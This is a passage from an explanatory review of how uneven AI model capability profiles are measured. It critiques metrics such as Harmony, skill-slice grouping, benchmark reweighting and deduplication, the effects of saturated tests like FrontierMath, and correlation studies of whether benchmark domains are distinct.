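| Five groups of 20% | 54, 52, 50, 48, 46 | 2.8 | 0.87 |

The model in the first row is perfectly even but gets a Harmony of only 0.47, because one group holds most of the questions. The second model has a 40-point gap but gets a perfect 1, because the overall accuracy is exactly halfway between two groups of equal size, which gives both the same closeness value however far apart they are. Uzunoğlu and colleagues use almost this case to explain why averages mislead: a model that scores 90% in microbiology and 50% in plant biology has an average that describes neither. If those were the only two groups and they were equally large, the model's Harmony would still be 1.

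The last two rows have the same Harmony although one profile is five times as spread out as the other. The width *b* is based on the gaps between the groups, so doubling every gap also doubles *b* and leaves the score unchanged, unless the gaps are small enough for the 2-point minimum to apply. Harmony therefore depends on the pattern of the gaps and the sizes of the groups, but hardly at all on how large the gaps are, so it can't replace a standard deviation as a measure of how uneven a model is.

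The validation experiments mainly test the grouping method. In one, Uzunoğlu and colleagues mixed questions from four subjects and varied one subject's share between 30% and 70%. Harmony calculated from the method's groups closely tracked Harmony calculated from the true subjects. This is good evidence that the groups are sensible, but the experiment doesn't test whether the Harmony formula captures evenness, because both calculations use it.

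The groups match MMLU's high school subjects fairly well. Their adjusted Rand index was 55.4, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 100 is a perfect match, and their normalised mutual information, another measure of agreement, was 62.1. Both were the highest scores among the ten methods tested, though the next best method, which used a model's internal representation of each question and answer, scored 51.3 and 59.6. Many questions are still grouped with questions from other subjects, but this is not necessarily an error, since a history question about disease might have more in common with biology questions.

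#### Different groups for different models

Each model has its own groups because the grouping depends on the model's predictions. Uzunoğlu and colleagues defend this choice by arguing that a benchmark can be reliable for one model and unreliable for another. That is reasonable for auditing a benchmark, but it makes comparisons between models hard to interpret. If one model has a Harmony of 0.8 and another 0.7, the second may have a different pattern of gaps, or its questions may have fallen into less equal groups.

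Models differ considerably in which questions they treat as alike. Within a model family, the correlation between two models' similarity values for the same pairs of questions averaged 0.58, with 0.67 for Llama and 0.38 for Gemma. *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes* (2026) found much weaker agreement on a related property, how uncertain a model is about each question. Among small models, the average rank correlation ranged from 0.03 on MMLU to 0.18 on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge. Uncertainty is not the same as similarity between questions, but this result is another reason not to assume that groups based on one model's probabilities will suit another model.

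In one example, Uzunoğlu and colleagues list three groups of MMLU college biology questions, on which the small model Qwen3-0.6B scored 45.9%, 51.4% and 45.7%. The formula gives those groups a Harmony of about 0.64, but they list it as 0.951. Perhaps the listed value comes from groups specific to that model, while the table shows one set of groups for all five Qwen models.

### Harmony on 19 benchmarks

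Uzunoğlu and colleagues calculated Harmony for 36 open models on 19 multiple-choice benchmarks. The models came from five families and ranged in size from 0.6 billion to 70 billion parameters. Larger models had lower Harmony in the Qwen and Llama families and higher Harmony in Gemma and OLMo. The opening of an appendix reverses the Qwen and Gemma results, but later paragraphs there match the main text. In two OLMo models, Harmony dipped early in training and then rose, while accuracy increased only slightly.

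These results show that size alone doesn't predict Harmony. They are weaker evidence that larger Qwen models have more uneven skills, because the groups also changed with model size. A fairer comparison would keep the groups fixed. The researchers did this when they measured how evenly accuracy improved from one model size to the next, using the smallest model's groups for the whole family. Improvements were more even among the larger Qwen, Llama and OLMo models and less even among the larger Gemma models. Harmony fell with size in Qwen and Llama, even though their improvements became more even.

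In another experiment, the researchers removed questions that were too similar to others. Accuracy stayed about the same on benchmarks with high Harmony but often changed significantly on those with low Harmony. They take this as a sign that low-Harmony benchmarks give misleading totals. However, they also removed more questions from those benchmarks. By their formula, a benchmark with a Harmony of 0.9 loses about 7% of its questions and one with 0.5 loses about 24%. Removing more questions gives accuracy more room to change, so the comparison would have been more convincing if every benchmark had lost the same share.

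Their most prominent example is ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions in which they say biology overshadows subjects such as geography, physics and chemistry. But in the appendix's breakdown into seven groups, biology makes up only 24.1% of the questions, less than the 32.6% in a general group called "Scientific Principles and Processes". Counting all seven groups equally would change the overall score of each of the five Qwen models by no more than 0.3 points. A test can be unbalanced without giving a misleading average if models do about equally well on its large and small groups.

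College physics shows larger differences. Qwen3-14B scored 69.6% overall and Qwen3-4B scored 58.8%, but the smaller model did better in special relativity, by 71.4% to 57.1%, and in electromagnetism, by 83.3% to 66.7%. Uzunoğlu and colleagues see this as evidence that totals hide relative strengths. But the test has about 100 questions, only six of them on electromagnetism, and the smaller model's lead comes from one question in electromagnetism and two in special relativity.

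### Grouping questions by skill

Moayeri, Balachandran and colleagues (2024), in *Unearthing Skill-Level Insights for Understanding Trade-Offs of Foundation Models*, regrouped far more questions, about 46,000 from 12 benchmarks, and checked whether the results held for questions outside each calculation. Most of the benchmarks combine text with images. For each question, OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote out a solution and named the skill used at every step, from broad terms to narrow ones. A step in a music question might be labeled "perception", "visual recognition", "symbol identification" and "treble clef recognition".

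A "skill-slice" is all the questions that share a skill, whichever benchmark they come from. Merging near-identical skill names left 332 slices with at least 100 questions each. The average question has about 15 skill labels, so the slices overlap. This means they can't be used to divide variance into parts within and between groups, which requires each question to belong to only one group.

GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had overall accuracies within 0.4 percentage points of one another, but they differed by as much as 20 points on individual skills. Compared with the average of the other two, Gemini was 18 points better at computing molar mass and 19 points worse at applying constitutional law. GPT-4o was 16.7 points ahead at identifying traffic signals.

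Improvements between generations were uneven too. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained nearly 50 points over Claude 3 Opus in many legal skills, while Gemini 1.5 Pro did not improve on Gemini 1.0 at understanding legal procedures. All these models are from 2024 or earlier, so their particular strengths are weak evidence about current systems.

Moayeri and colleagues picked these examples because the gaps were large. Among hundreds of slices, some of the largest gaps will be partly due to chance, especially in slices with little more than 100 questions. To test whether the differences were real, they built a router, a program that sends each question to the model with the best record in the skills that question requires. They excluded the question itself when calculating those records. The router was up to 3.2 points more accurate than the individual models across all 12 benchmarks, and between 3.5 and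 6.8 points more accurate on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. It could not have gained this much if the differences were only noise. The gains are much smaller than 20 points because most questions don't depend on a skill where one model leads by that much.

Another test compared skill scores on MMLU-Pro, which is text only, with scores for the same skills on the benchmarks with images. The correlation was at least 0.79 for each of the three models. A model's strong and weak skills are therefore similar on very different questions, although part of this agreement may be because some skills are hard for every model.

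A low score in a slice may also reflect weakness in another skill that the same questions require. For instance, a model might fail questions about musical notes because it can't read the image. To isolate individual skills, Moayeri and colleagues wrote short questions about single steps and asked each one five times. Models gave contradictory answers more often on skills where their slice accuracy was low (correlation −0.675). This supports using slice scores as a rough guide, though a model that always makes the same mistake would count as consistent.

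### How reliable the labels are

Regrouping answers by subject or skill depends on a person or model labelling the questions correctly. In Moayeri and colleagues' study, other models judged 94.1% of GPT-4o's skill labels relevant, and human reviewers accepted 95.7% of a smaller sample. The labels were about as relevant for questions that GPT-4o got wrong as for those it got right. These checks do not show that GPT-4o listed every important skill or that another model would solve the question in the same way.

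*Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) used a language model to relabel questions from existing benchmarks by subject, skill and the country or culture concerned. On 307 questions that already had labels, the model got the skill right 96.7% of the time and the subject 87.1% of the time, even though it could give several subjects and only one had to match. Random labelling errors make skills look more even than they are. If the true scores on two equally large subjects differed by 40 points, and 13% of the questions in each were labelled as the other, the measured gap would be about 30 points.

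More careful labelling takes human work. For *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026), people examined questions from 16 benchmarks, compared the labels and reasons given by two models, and chose the final labels. By contrast, *Evaluation Cards* (2026) covers 635 benchmarks but labels each one as a whole, using a model that saw only the benchmark's name. Its creators then corrected some misleading labels, such as the one for CyBench, a cybersecurity test that the model had filed only under software engineering. They leave a comparison of different taxonomies to future work.

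### Separating knowledge from type of task

A model may do badly in law because it lacks legal knowledge or because it reasons poorly about any subject. *ReLE* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a Chinese-language evaluation system designed to tell these causes apart. The system sorts each question by knowledge domain, such as finance or healthcare, and by one of four capabilities: knowledge retrieval, logical reasoning, following instructions and open-ended generation. The paper reports results for 304 models and gives the total number of questions as 207,843, but the cells in its grid of domains and capabilities add up to 175,971.

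Domain averages can differ just because the mix of questions does. In ReLE, logical reasoning makes up two thirds of the STEM questions but only about a sixth of the healthcare questions. Comparing scores for the same skill across domains would solve this problem, but Fang and colleagues report average scores for seven domains, one of which is "Reasoning & Math", and not for each skill within a domain. Their published results therefore don't show whether models that are weak in law struggle with its facts or its reasoning.

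Their main measure of unevenness, the anisotropy index, reflects how the order of models changes between dimensions more than how widely any one model's scores vary. They divide the test into 22 dimensions, correlate the models' scores for every pair of dimensions, and subtract the average correlation from 1. The index was 0.74, so the average correlation was only 0.26, and a model's standing in one dimension was a poor guide to its standing in another. Like any correlation between models, the index misses a gap between dimensions that every model shares.

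The index also depends on how finely the test is divided. Suppose 21 dimensions had equal spreads across models and every pair had a correlation of 0.26. Averaging them in groups of three to form seven domains would raise the correlation between domains to 0.51, because averaging reduces the variation specific to each dimension. The index would fall from 0.74 to 0.49 with the same answers.

Fang and colleagues also ranked the models under three sets of weights, which emphasised language, professional knowledge or reasoning. The average model's best and worst ranks were 11.4 places apart, compared with about 5 places when the researchers reweighted two older Chinese benchmarks, C-Eval and CLUE. With 304 models in the table, a move of 11 places can reflect a small difference in score. If overall scores are roughly normally distributed with the reported averages and standard deviations, about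 13 models share each percentage point near the middle of the table, so a move of 11 places there takes less than one point. The comparison with the older benchmarks is more informative, because their scores are bunched near the top, which would tend to make ranks less stable, yet their ranks moved less. This suggests that ReLE's domains are less alike than those of C-Eval and CLUE.

Even a real difference between domains can come from something as mundane as the format a test requires. Models specialised for agent work, in which a model uses software tools to carry out tasks, averaged 74.8 in tool use, against 62.4 for commercial models in general. Fang and colleagues attribute this mainly to format, because the specialised models had been trained on the exact form of tool request that the test uses. General models often lost points for wordy answers or for not using the required format.

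ReLE defines a measure of spread within a model. The measure adjusts the model's 22 scores for difficulty, then divides their standard deviation by their mean plus 0.1. The paper reports no values for it, so it doesn't establish how uneven a typical model is or whether newer models are more even.

### Sub-fields of science

*LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity* (Mathur, Boscoboinik and colleagues, 2026) tests for unevenness within science. Its benchmark, SciAidanBench, has 155 open-ended questions, such as a request for an experiment to detect a new fundamental force. A model keeps proposing ideas until one is incoherent or too similar to an earlier one, and its score is the number of acceptable ideas. The questions cover six sciences, and the researchers split physics into four sub-fields: fundamental physics, astrophysics, condensed matter physics and synchrotron physics, which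 uses intense X-rays from particle accelerators.

The five best models had uneven profiles with different peaks. Gemini 2.5 Pro did well in condensed matter physics and worse in nanoscience, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with extended reasoning, was strongest in neuroscience and weaker in fundamental physics. Merging the four physics sub-fields would combine Gemini's strength and Claude's weakness with other results and could hide both. But the nine sub-fields average only about 17 questions each, and the number of ideas a model produces varies greatly between questions, so some of the peaks may be due to chance.

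Stronger models also had a wider range of scores across individual questions. Mathur and colleagues interpret this as bursts of creativity on some questions and limited performance on others. Part of the wider range may come from the scoring, which has no upper limit. A model that produced three times as many ideas as another on every question would have three times the range, even with the same relative strengths. On a test scored in percentages, the best models' scores get squeezed together near 100%.

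Mathur and colleagues also built a router that gives all the questions in a sub-field to the model that scored highest there. It matched or beat the best single model in every sub-field. But they chose those models using the same 155 questions they tested the router on, so it would have looked good even if the differences between models were mostly luck. Moayeri and colleagues' router is better evidence that models have different strengths, because it chose a model for each question using only results from other questions.

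## Experiments that change which benchmarks count

Researchers can also change a profile by adding benchmarks, dropping them or weighting some more than others. Most of these experiments measure changes in the ranking of models, not in the spread of scores within each model's profile.

### How easily the winner changes

*The Benchmark Lottery* (Dehghani, Tay and colleagues, 2021) re-ranked 55 models by their scores on only some of the eight tasks in SuperGLUE, a language-understanding suite. The 70 possible choices of four tasks produced six different winners, and almost 60 of them gave conflicting orders for the top three places. The number of winners doesn't show how often each came first, so one model may have won most of the time. Many of the models were variants of a single design, the transformer, and small differences in score may have been enough to reorder them.

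Two organisations that test models rank OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 in opposite orders. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) puts Astra 5 points behind Fable on the firm's Intelligence Index. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* puts Astra 2 points ahead on the Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI. The indices use different benchmarks and combine them differently, and either difference could explain the disagreement.

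### Diverse suites and unstable rankings

Choosing four tasks out of eight gives the other four a weight of zero. Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, studied smaller changes in weight. They calculated the effect of replacing a share of a task's correct answers with random ones. This moves every model's score on the task towards chance by the same proportion. The models keep their order on that task, but the gaps between them shrink, so the task has less influence on the average. Zhang and Hardt then used an algorithm to search for the shares that changed the overall ranking most.

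Zhang and Hardt compared this worst case with each suite's diversity, which is 0 if every task ranks the models the same way and 1 if the rankings look random. The table shows three of their seven suites. GLUE is the predecessor of SuperGLUE, and OpenLLM is a public leaderboard that averages six tests.

| Suite | Diversity | Pairs of models that swap order | Largest move, as a share of the table |
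|---|---|---|---|
| SuperGLUE | 0.13 | 12% | 33% |
| GLUE | 0.16 | 11% | 72% |
| OpenLLM | 0.82 | 54% | 86% |

Diversity and the share of swapped pairs had a correlation of 0.96. Some of this correlation is unavoidable, because no set of positive weights can change the ranking if it is the same on every task. The worst cases are also extreme, since a task could lose 99% or more of its weight. But when no task could lose more than half its weight, one OpenLLM model could still move 45% of the way up or down the table. When Zhang and Hardt split ImageNet, an image-recognition test, into 20 random parts, the ranking hardly moved, so having many tasks does not by itself cause the instability.

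Some suites, including HELM, rank models by how often they beat one another, so even adding a model can reorder the rest. In Zhang and Hardt's example, two models are tied over nine tasks. Adding a third model that loses to one of them on all nine tasks and to the other on only six breaks the tie, although the first two models' answers haven't changed. Zhang and Hardt apply Arrow's theorem, a result about voting, to show that if tasks can rank the models in any order, no rule for combining the rankings can prevent this and also meet a few other basic conditions. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) describes one way around the theorem, which is to consider only sets of rankings with a certain structure.

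### From ten benchmarks to 148

In *Balance of Benchmarks*, Lin and Lin (2026) tested whether a larger pool of benchmarks ranks models more accurately. Their dataset, WildScores, contains 5,371 developer-reported scores for 354 model configurations (models with particular settings) on 148 benchmarks. Developers choose which benchmarks to report, so the average configuration has scores for only about 15 of the 148 (10.3%).

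A plain average of such patchy data would reward developers who report easy benchmarks. Lin and Lin instead give each model a single ability, θ, and fit a curve to each benchmark:

expected score = Φ(a(θ − b))

The function Φ rises from 0 to 1 in an S shape, *b* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *a* is how sharply scores rise with ability. A high score on an easy benchmark and a low score on a hard one can therefore give the same estimate of ability.

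To test the estimates, Lin and Lin hid whole families of related benchmarks, estimated the models' abilities from the rest, and compared how the estimates and the hidden scores ranked the models. They did this first with ten benchmarks from an older version of Artificial Analysis' index and then with the full pool, using the same models both times. In the strict panel, where every model had at least three of the ten scores, the average rank correlation rose from 0.804 with the ten benchmarks to 0.839 with the full pool. In a broader panel that required only one of the ten, it rose from 0.765 to 0.802.

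The improvement is modest, and part of it may depend on the method. A simpler method, which standardised the scores on each benchmark and averaged them, reached 0.819 with the ten benchmarks in the strict panel and gained only 0.008 from the full pool. Developers also test models under different conditions. When Lin and Lin removed 38 benchmarks with unresolved differences in version or settings, the gain in the broader panel was 0.024 and was no longer statistically significant after they corrected for multiple comparisons.

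### Balanced, random and single-domain suites

Moving from ten benchmarks to the full pool changes both the number of benchmarks and the mix of domains. Lin and Lin varied these separately using BIG-bench, where they had nearly complete scores for 30 older model configurations on 143 tasks. They compared balanced suites, sampled across the keyword domains, with random suites and suites drawn from a single domain.

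With ten tasks, the balanced suite had an average correlation of 0.166 with hidden tasks. Single-domain suites did about as well, ranging from 0.022 lower for reasoning tasks to 0.012 higher for multilingual tasks. Ten tasks chosen completely at random scored 0.042 lower than the balanced suite. Adding tasks mattered more than choosing the domain. A balanced suite of 50 tasks scored 0.064 higher than one of ten, and the full pool reached 0.249.

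These correlations are all low, so no suite was a good guide to how the models would rank on a hidden task.

### Listing a benchmark more than once

*Re-listing* means entering the same or nearly the same benchmark in a suite more than once, which gives it extra weight. This can happen unintentionally. The OpenVLM Leaderboard, which ranks models that handle images, averages eight benchmarks, including MathVista and MMStar. 345 of MMStar's 1,500 questions come from MathVista, and Lin and Lin found one question about a timetable, with the same four answer choices, in both.

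Lin and Lin reduce the weight of benchmarks that have similar descriptions. A language model first turns each benchmark's written description into a list of numbers, which represents a direction in space. The angle between two directions, *d*, measures how different the descriptions are. The weights then follow in three steps:

kᵢⱼ = exp(−dᵢⱼ² / 2h²)

ρᵢ = Σⱼ kᵢⱼ

uᵢ = 1 / ρᵢ

The first step turns each angle into a similarity, which is 1 for identical descriptions and falls towards 0 as they diverge. The width *h* sets how quickly it falls, and Lin and Lin set *h* to a quarter of the median angle. The second step adds up a benchmark's similarities to all the benchmarks in the pool, including itself, so the total is larger when more of them resemble it. The third step divides one by that total to get the benchmark's weight. Lin and Lin then rescale the weights so that they average 1.

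Before rescaling, a benchmark unlike any other has a total of 1 and a weight of 1. Five identical benchmarks each have a total of 5 and a weight of one fifth, so together they count as one. If two benchmarks have a similarity of 0.5 to each other, each has a weight of two thirds, so the pair counts as one and a third.

To test the weights, Lin and Lin added four copies of each of eight WildScores benchmarks, one benchmark at a time. With equal weights, the copies moved the 354 configurations by 1.95 places on average. With the new weights, the average was 0.63 places, or 0.96 when the copies had reworded descriptions. Some moves were much larger than these averages. One configuration moved 44 places even with exact copies and the new weights.

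#### When only some models report the copy

The advantage disappeared when only a quarter of the models with reported scores on the original benchmark also had them on the copies. The benchmark's weight is split equally among the original and its four copies, so it counts fully for a model with scores on all five but only a fifth as much for a model with a score on the original alone. Lin and Lin solved this by calculating each model's weights from only the benchmarks on which it has scores.

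Berriaud and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces*, take a more theoretical approach to duplicates. They start with conditions that any fair set of weights should meet. For example, every task must have a weight above zero, near-copies must have nearly equal weights, and adding a near-copy must not noticeably change the weights of very different tasks.

They then construct weights that meet the conditions. Each task is a point in space, surrounded by a ball of the same size. A task's weight is its share of the space the balls cover, with any overlap divided equally among the tasks whose balls contain it. If two tasks are almost identical and a third is far away, the first two each get about a quarter of the weight and the third gets about half. Their proof covers ordinary straight-line distance, and they let the suite's designer decide how to measure the distance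 between tasks.

Berriaud and Wattenhofer did not try their weights on real benchmark scores, but Lin and Lin tested a related rule from *Breaking the Illusion of Artificial Consensus* (2026), which extends the approach to other kinds of distance. The table shows how many places the average configuration moved under each method.

| Share of models reporting the copies | Equal weights | Lin and Lin's shared weights | Lin and Lin's weights for each model | Berriaud and Wattenhofer's rule |
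|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.95 | 0.63 | 0.27 | 0.14 |
| 75% | 1.61 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.33 |
| 50% | 1.20 | 0.71 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| 25% | 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.15 | 0.65 |

Berriaud and Wattenhofer's rule works best when every model reports scores on the copied benchmarks; otherwise, separate weights for each model work best. The benefit of these methods is stability, since none of them predicts hidden benchmarks much better than equal weights do.

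#### Similar descriptions and different scores

Benchmarks with similar descriptions can give very different results. WildScores includes RULER, a test of how well models handle long texts, in six versions that differ in text length. Under Lin and Lin's shared weights, the six count as about 2.6 benchmarks. But the small model Apertus-8B-Instruct scored 91.2% at the shortest length and 61.4% at the longest one reported for it. A profile that averages the lengths would hide this 30-point gap.

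Lin and Lin also checked whether the same models did unexpectedly well on tasks with similar descriptions. Across 8,099 pairs of BIG-bench tasks, the correlation between similarity in descriptions and similarity in which models did unexpectedly well was 0.014, which was indistinguishable from zero. Weights based on descriptions therefore protect against listing a test twice, but they may miss that two tests with different descriptions measure the same skill.

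### From rankings to spread

The results so far concern how models rank, but changing the benchmark suite can alter spread without changing the ranking. For example, extra copies of the mathematics test would lower Gemini 2.5 Pro's jaggedness index but leave Gemini 3 Pro ahead of it on both tests. If the copies together carried the weight of one test, a weighted version of the index would return to the original value of 1.50.

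To learn how changing the suite affects spread, researchers would need every model's score on each benchmark in the suite, both before and after the change. They would also have to put the scores on a common scale, such as comparison with people, and subtract the noise. WildScores is a poor source for this because two models may share hardly any benchmarks. Lin and Lin's ability estimate can't show unevenness because, by design, it gives each model only one number.

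Another of their tests comes closer. Using Artificial Analysis' scores for 605 configurations on 14 benchmarks, they hid one benchmark at a time and predicted how the models would rank on it. A simple average of the other scores predicted the ranking well, with a correlation of 0.878. They then removed the part of the ranking that reflects a model's general level, leaving how much better or worse each model did on the hidden benchmark than its other results would suggest. The simple average barely predicted this difference, with a correlation of 0.046, while a method that gave more weight to benchmarks with descriptions similar to the hidden one's reached 0.483.

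This suggests that models have relative strengths that carry over from one benchmark to another, and that an overall average does not show them. The descriptions explain only part of the result, because the correlation still averaged 0.358 when Lin and Lin shuffled the descriptions at random. The correlation also does not show how large the strengths are, which a measure of spread would need.

### Tests built from failures

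Some benchmarks contain only tasks that models failed, so models initially score low on them whatever skill they are meant to test. BIG-Bench Hard, for example, consists of tasks on which models trailed people. Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level academic questions, applied a similar filter to individual questions, generally rejecting those that leading models answered correctly.

A filter like this can make a model look weak in a subject where it isn't. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of answering each of 1,000 history questions correctly. If the test's makers ask it every question once and keep only the ones it gets wrong, about 500 remain, and its score on them from that first try is zero. On a second try it would score about 50%, because its failures were bad luck. In practice some questions are harder than others, so filtering usually makes the test harder too. The bad luck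 doesn't lower the scores of models that weren't used in the filtering, so they can look better than the models that were.

Adamczewski and Bloom's *FrontierMath Erdős* presents a recent benchmark that selects even more strictly for difficulty. It consists of 68 conjectures associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős that were still unsolved in August 2026. To solve one, a model must prove or disprove it in a form that the proof-checking program Lean accepts. Bloom, a mathematician, picked the 68 from 652 open problems for their interest and difficulty, an approach Epoch AI calls "highly subjective" in *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős*. With a budget of $300 per problem, GPT-6 Astra solved two problems (3%), and the four other models solved none. These scores measure progress on open problems, and a profile that used them as its mathematics score would show a severe weakness in mathematics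 for models that are better at it than almost anyone.

### Retiring saturated tests

Researchers stop using a benchmark once it is saturated. According to Dehghani and colleagues, they often then write a harder version, as happened with the reading test SQuAD. Retiring the old test removes a high score from the profile, and the harder version often adds a low one, even though the model has not become worse.

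OpenAI's release announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists the model's scores as 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4 (research-level mathematics), 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 (puzzles), 100% on ExploitBench (cybersecurity) and 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0 (computer use). The first three benchmarks are saturated, and the table shows how replacing or retiring them changes the mean and standard deviation.

| Benchmarks counted | Scores (%) | Mean | Standard deviation |
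|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 98, 99.9, 100, 72.6 | 92.6 | 11.6 |
| FrontierMath Erdős replaces Tier 4 | 3, 99.9, 100, 72.6 | 68.9 | 39.6 |
| FrontierMath Erdős and OSWorld 2.0 only | 3, 72.6 | 37.8 | 34.8 |
| OSWorld 2.0 only | 72.6 | 72.6 | 0 |

The first replacement more than triples the spread and changes mathematics from one of Astra's strengths to its greatest weakness. Retiring all three saturated tests without replacing them leaves nothing to compare. None of the rows is a fair measure of Astra's unevenness, because the scores are raw percentages on tests of very different difficulty and OpenAI chose to highlight the first four.

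#### How fast FrontierMath Tier 4 changed

A benchmark can go from a weakness to a strength in little more than a year. When Epoch AI launched FrontierMath Tier 4 in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. QbitAI (量子位) reported in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026 and solved the last problem that no AI had solved. Epoch AI declared the tier saturated. The two records in between in the table come from Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* and *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. The last column shows the standard deviation of a two-domain profile, assuming the score in the other domain stayed at 70%.

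| Record | Tier 4 score (%) | Standard deviation with a fixed 70% |
|---|---|---|
| Best at launch, July 2025 | about 5 | 32.5 |
| GPT-5 Pro | 13 | 28.5 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 38 | 16.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 97.6 | 13.8 |

Epoch AI scored the earlier models on 48 problems, but version 2 of the test, released in June 2026, has 43, two of them public, according to systems-analysis.ru. Astra's 97.6% is therefore probably 40 of the 41 private problems. Dropping problems can explain only a little of the rise. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 18 of the original 48, and even if all 18 were among the 41 private problems that remained, its score would have been 44%.

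With so few problems, the score also depends on which ones count. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 55% of the 20 problems that Epoch AI had kept from OpenAI, but only 25% of the 28 that OpenAI could see. Epoch AI did not find the difference statistically significant.

Even at launch, Tier 4 was a poor measure of mathematics as a whole. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 13.2 out of 15 on AIME 2025 when no model could solve more than a few Tier 4 problems. In the invented profile, the last two rows have nearly the same spread, but mathematics is the weaker domain for GPT-5.4 Pro and the stronger one for GPT-6 Astra. A model between them that scored 70% on Tier 4 would have had no spread.

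## Correlation studies of whether the named domains are distinct

A profile that lists reasoning and knowledge separately is informative only if they are separate skills in the models tested. If they are the same skill, it counts twice in the spread, much as a benchmark listed twice would. To find out, researchers test many models on many benchmarks and use correlations to check which benchmarks rank the models similarly.

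Even if one general ability explains most scores, a model could still have very uneven skills, because correlations don't measure the size of the gaps between its scores.

### Convergent and discriminant validity

Psychologists use correlations to check construct validity, which is how well a test measures the skill its makers say it measures. A test has *convergent validity* if its scores correlate with scores on other tests of the same skill, and *discriminant validity* if they correlate less with scores on tests of different skills. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Validity*, a textbook chapter on AI evaluation, gives the example of GSM8K (school mathematics) and MATH (competition problems). Models that do well on one should do well on the other, and GSM8K scores should correlate less with scores on tests of common sense. If all benchmarks correlated equally with one another, there would be no evidence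 of a separate mathematical skill.

Scores on two tests can also correlate because the tests use the same method, such as multiple choice. In 1959 the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed measuring each of several traits by each of several methods, to separate the effect of a shared trait from that of a shared method. Makers of AI benchmarks have not coordinated to cover every combination of skill and method, so researchers have to use the combinations that exist.

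### Tests of reasoning and knowledge

Desai and colleagues ran the largest check of this kind on benchmark labels, covering 53 models with 0.5 billion to 685 billion parameters and 56 capability and safety benchmarks. They dropped four benchmarks because of saturation and four others because models lost marks for the format of their answers. In bAbI, one of the four dropped over format, the prompt required a one-word answer, but 52 of the 1,000 questions needed two words, and 47 models scored zero on those questions.

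Desai and colleagues labelled each of the remaining 48 benchmarks by what its makers claimed it measured, then calculated the rank correlation for every pair. Outside summarisation, which was distinct, pairs of capability benchmarks with different labels correlated as strongly on average as pairs with the same label. The difference between the two averages was zero to two decimal places. It was also close to zero when they analysed the 27 models released before October 2024 and the 26 newer ones separately.

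For each pair of benchmarks, they also hid some of the individual answers and predicted which were correct, using either one ability score per model or a separate score for each benchmark. They measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that the method rates a randomly chosen correct answer as more likely to be correct than a randomly chosen wrong one. Using separate scores raised the AUC by only 0.011 when one benchmark was labelled reasoning and the other knowledge, compared with 0.016 for two reasoning benchmarks and 0.002 for two knowledge benchmarks. Reasoning tests therefore differed from one another at least as much as they differed from knowledge tests. Knowledge tests were a little more alike, so a distinct knowledge skill remains possible.

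The method can detect large differences between domains. Refusal benchmarks score models on declining harmful requests, and over-refusal benchmarks score them on answering harmless requests that look harmful. Models that did well on one tended to do badly on the other, with an average correlation of −0.42. Using separate ability scores for the two raised the AUC by 0.062.

Desai and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison does not control for general ability, which may affect a model's results on nearly every benchmark. Their sample covers a wide range of model sizes, so the largest models probably beat the smallest at both reasoning and knowledge, which could hide smaller differences between the two skills. Such differences probably exist, since Lin and Lin found relative strengths that carried over from one benchmark to another.

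### Answer format and mislabelled tests

Desai and colleagues also tested whether format matters more than label. They sorted the benchmarks labelled reasoning, comprehension or refusal into three formats: multiple choice, short answers compared with a key, and free text marked by another language model. They used a regression to estimate how much a shared label and a shared format each added to the agreement between two benchmarks. The coefficient was 0.275 for format and 0.138 for label. When they distinguished only between marking by a language model and all other formats, the coefficient was 0.526 for format and −0.058 for label.

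These figures may overstate the effect of format. In this comparison, language models grade all but one of the refusal tests and no other tests, so the regression has little data for separating the effect of format from that of the label. The exception, a multiple-choice version of the refusal test SG-Bench, grouped with other multiple-choice tests rather than with the other refusal tests. This supports the importance of format, but it is only one benchmark.

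Bias tests give clearer evidence. A model's rank for gender bias on one test correlated much more strongly with its rank for racial bias on the same test than with its rank for gender bias on another test. The average correlations differed by 0.72. A profile with separate domains for gender and racial bias could therefore change a lot depending on which tests were used.

Correlations can also show that a test has the wrong label. BBQ is a bias test about social situations in which a stereotype might suggest an answer. In one question, the model is told only that Maria and John often go to the gym together, and is asked who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell, and a model might choose John because of a stereotype or because it reasons badly. BBQ accuracy had a higher correlation with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, by 0.15 on average (95% confidence interval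 0.07 to 0.23). Because reasoning and knowledge tests rank models so similarly, BBQ accuracy may track general ability rather than reasoning in particular. Either way, using it as a model's fairness score gives the profile something close to another capability score.

Scores on another bias test, DecodingTrust-Fair, correlated more strongly with scores on knowledge benchmarks, but negatively. Models predict whether people earn more than $50,000 a year, and the test penalises differences between demographic groups. Desai and colleagues suggest that a model with more knowledge of real inequality may get a worse score.

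### How many abilities the scores suggest

*Factor analysis* looks for a few hidden variables, called factors, that could explain the correlations among many tests at once. Its basic equation is

x = Lf + e

Here *x* is a model's list of benchmark scores, *f* is a shorter list of its abilities, or factors, and *e* is the part of the scores that the abilities don't explain. The table *L* contains the loadings, which show how strongly each benchmark depends on each ability. Researchers usually name a factor after the benchmarks with the highest loadings on it.

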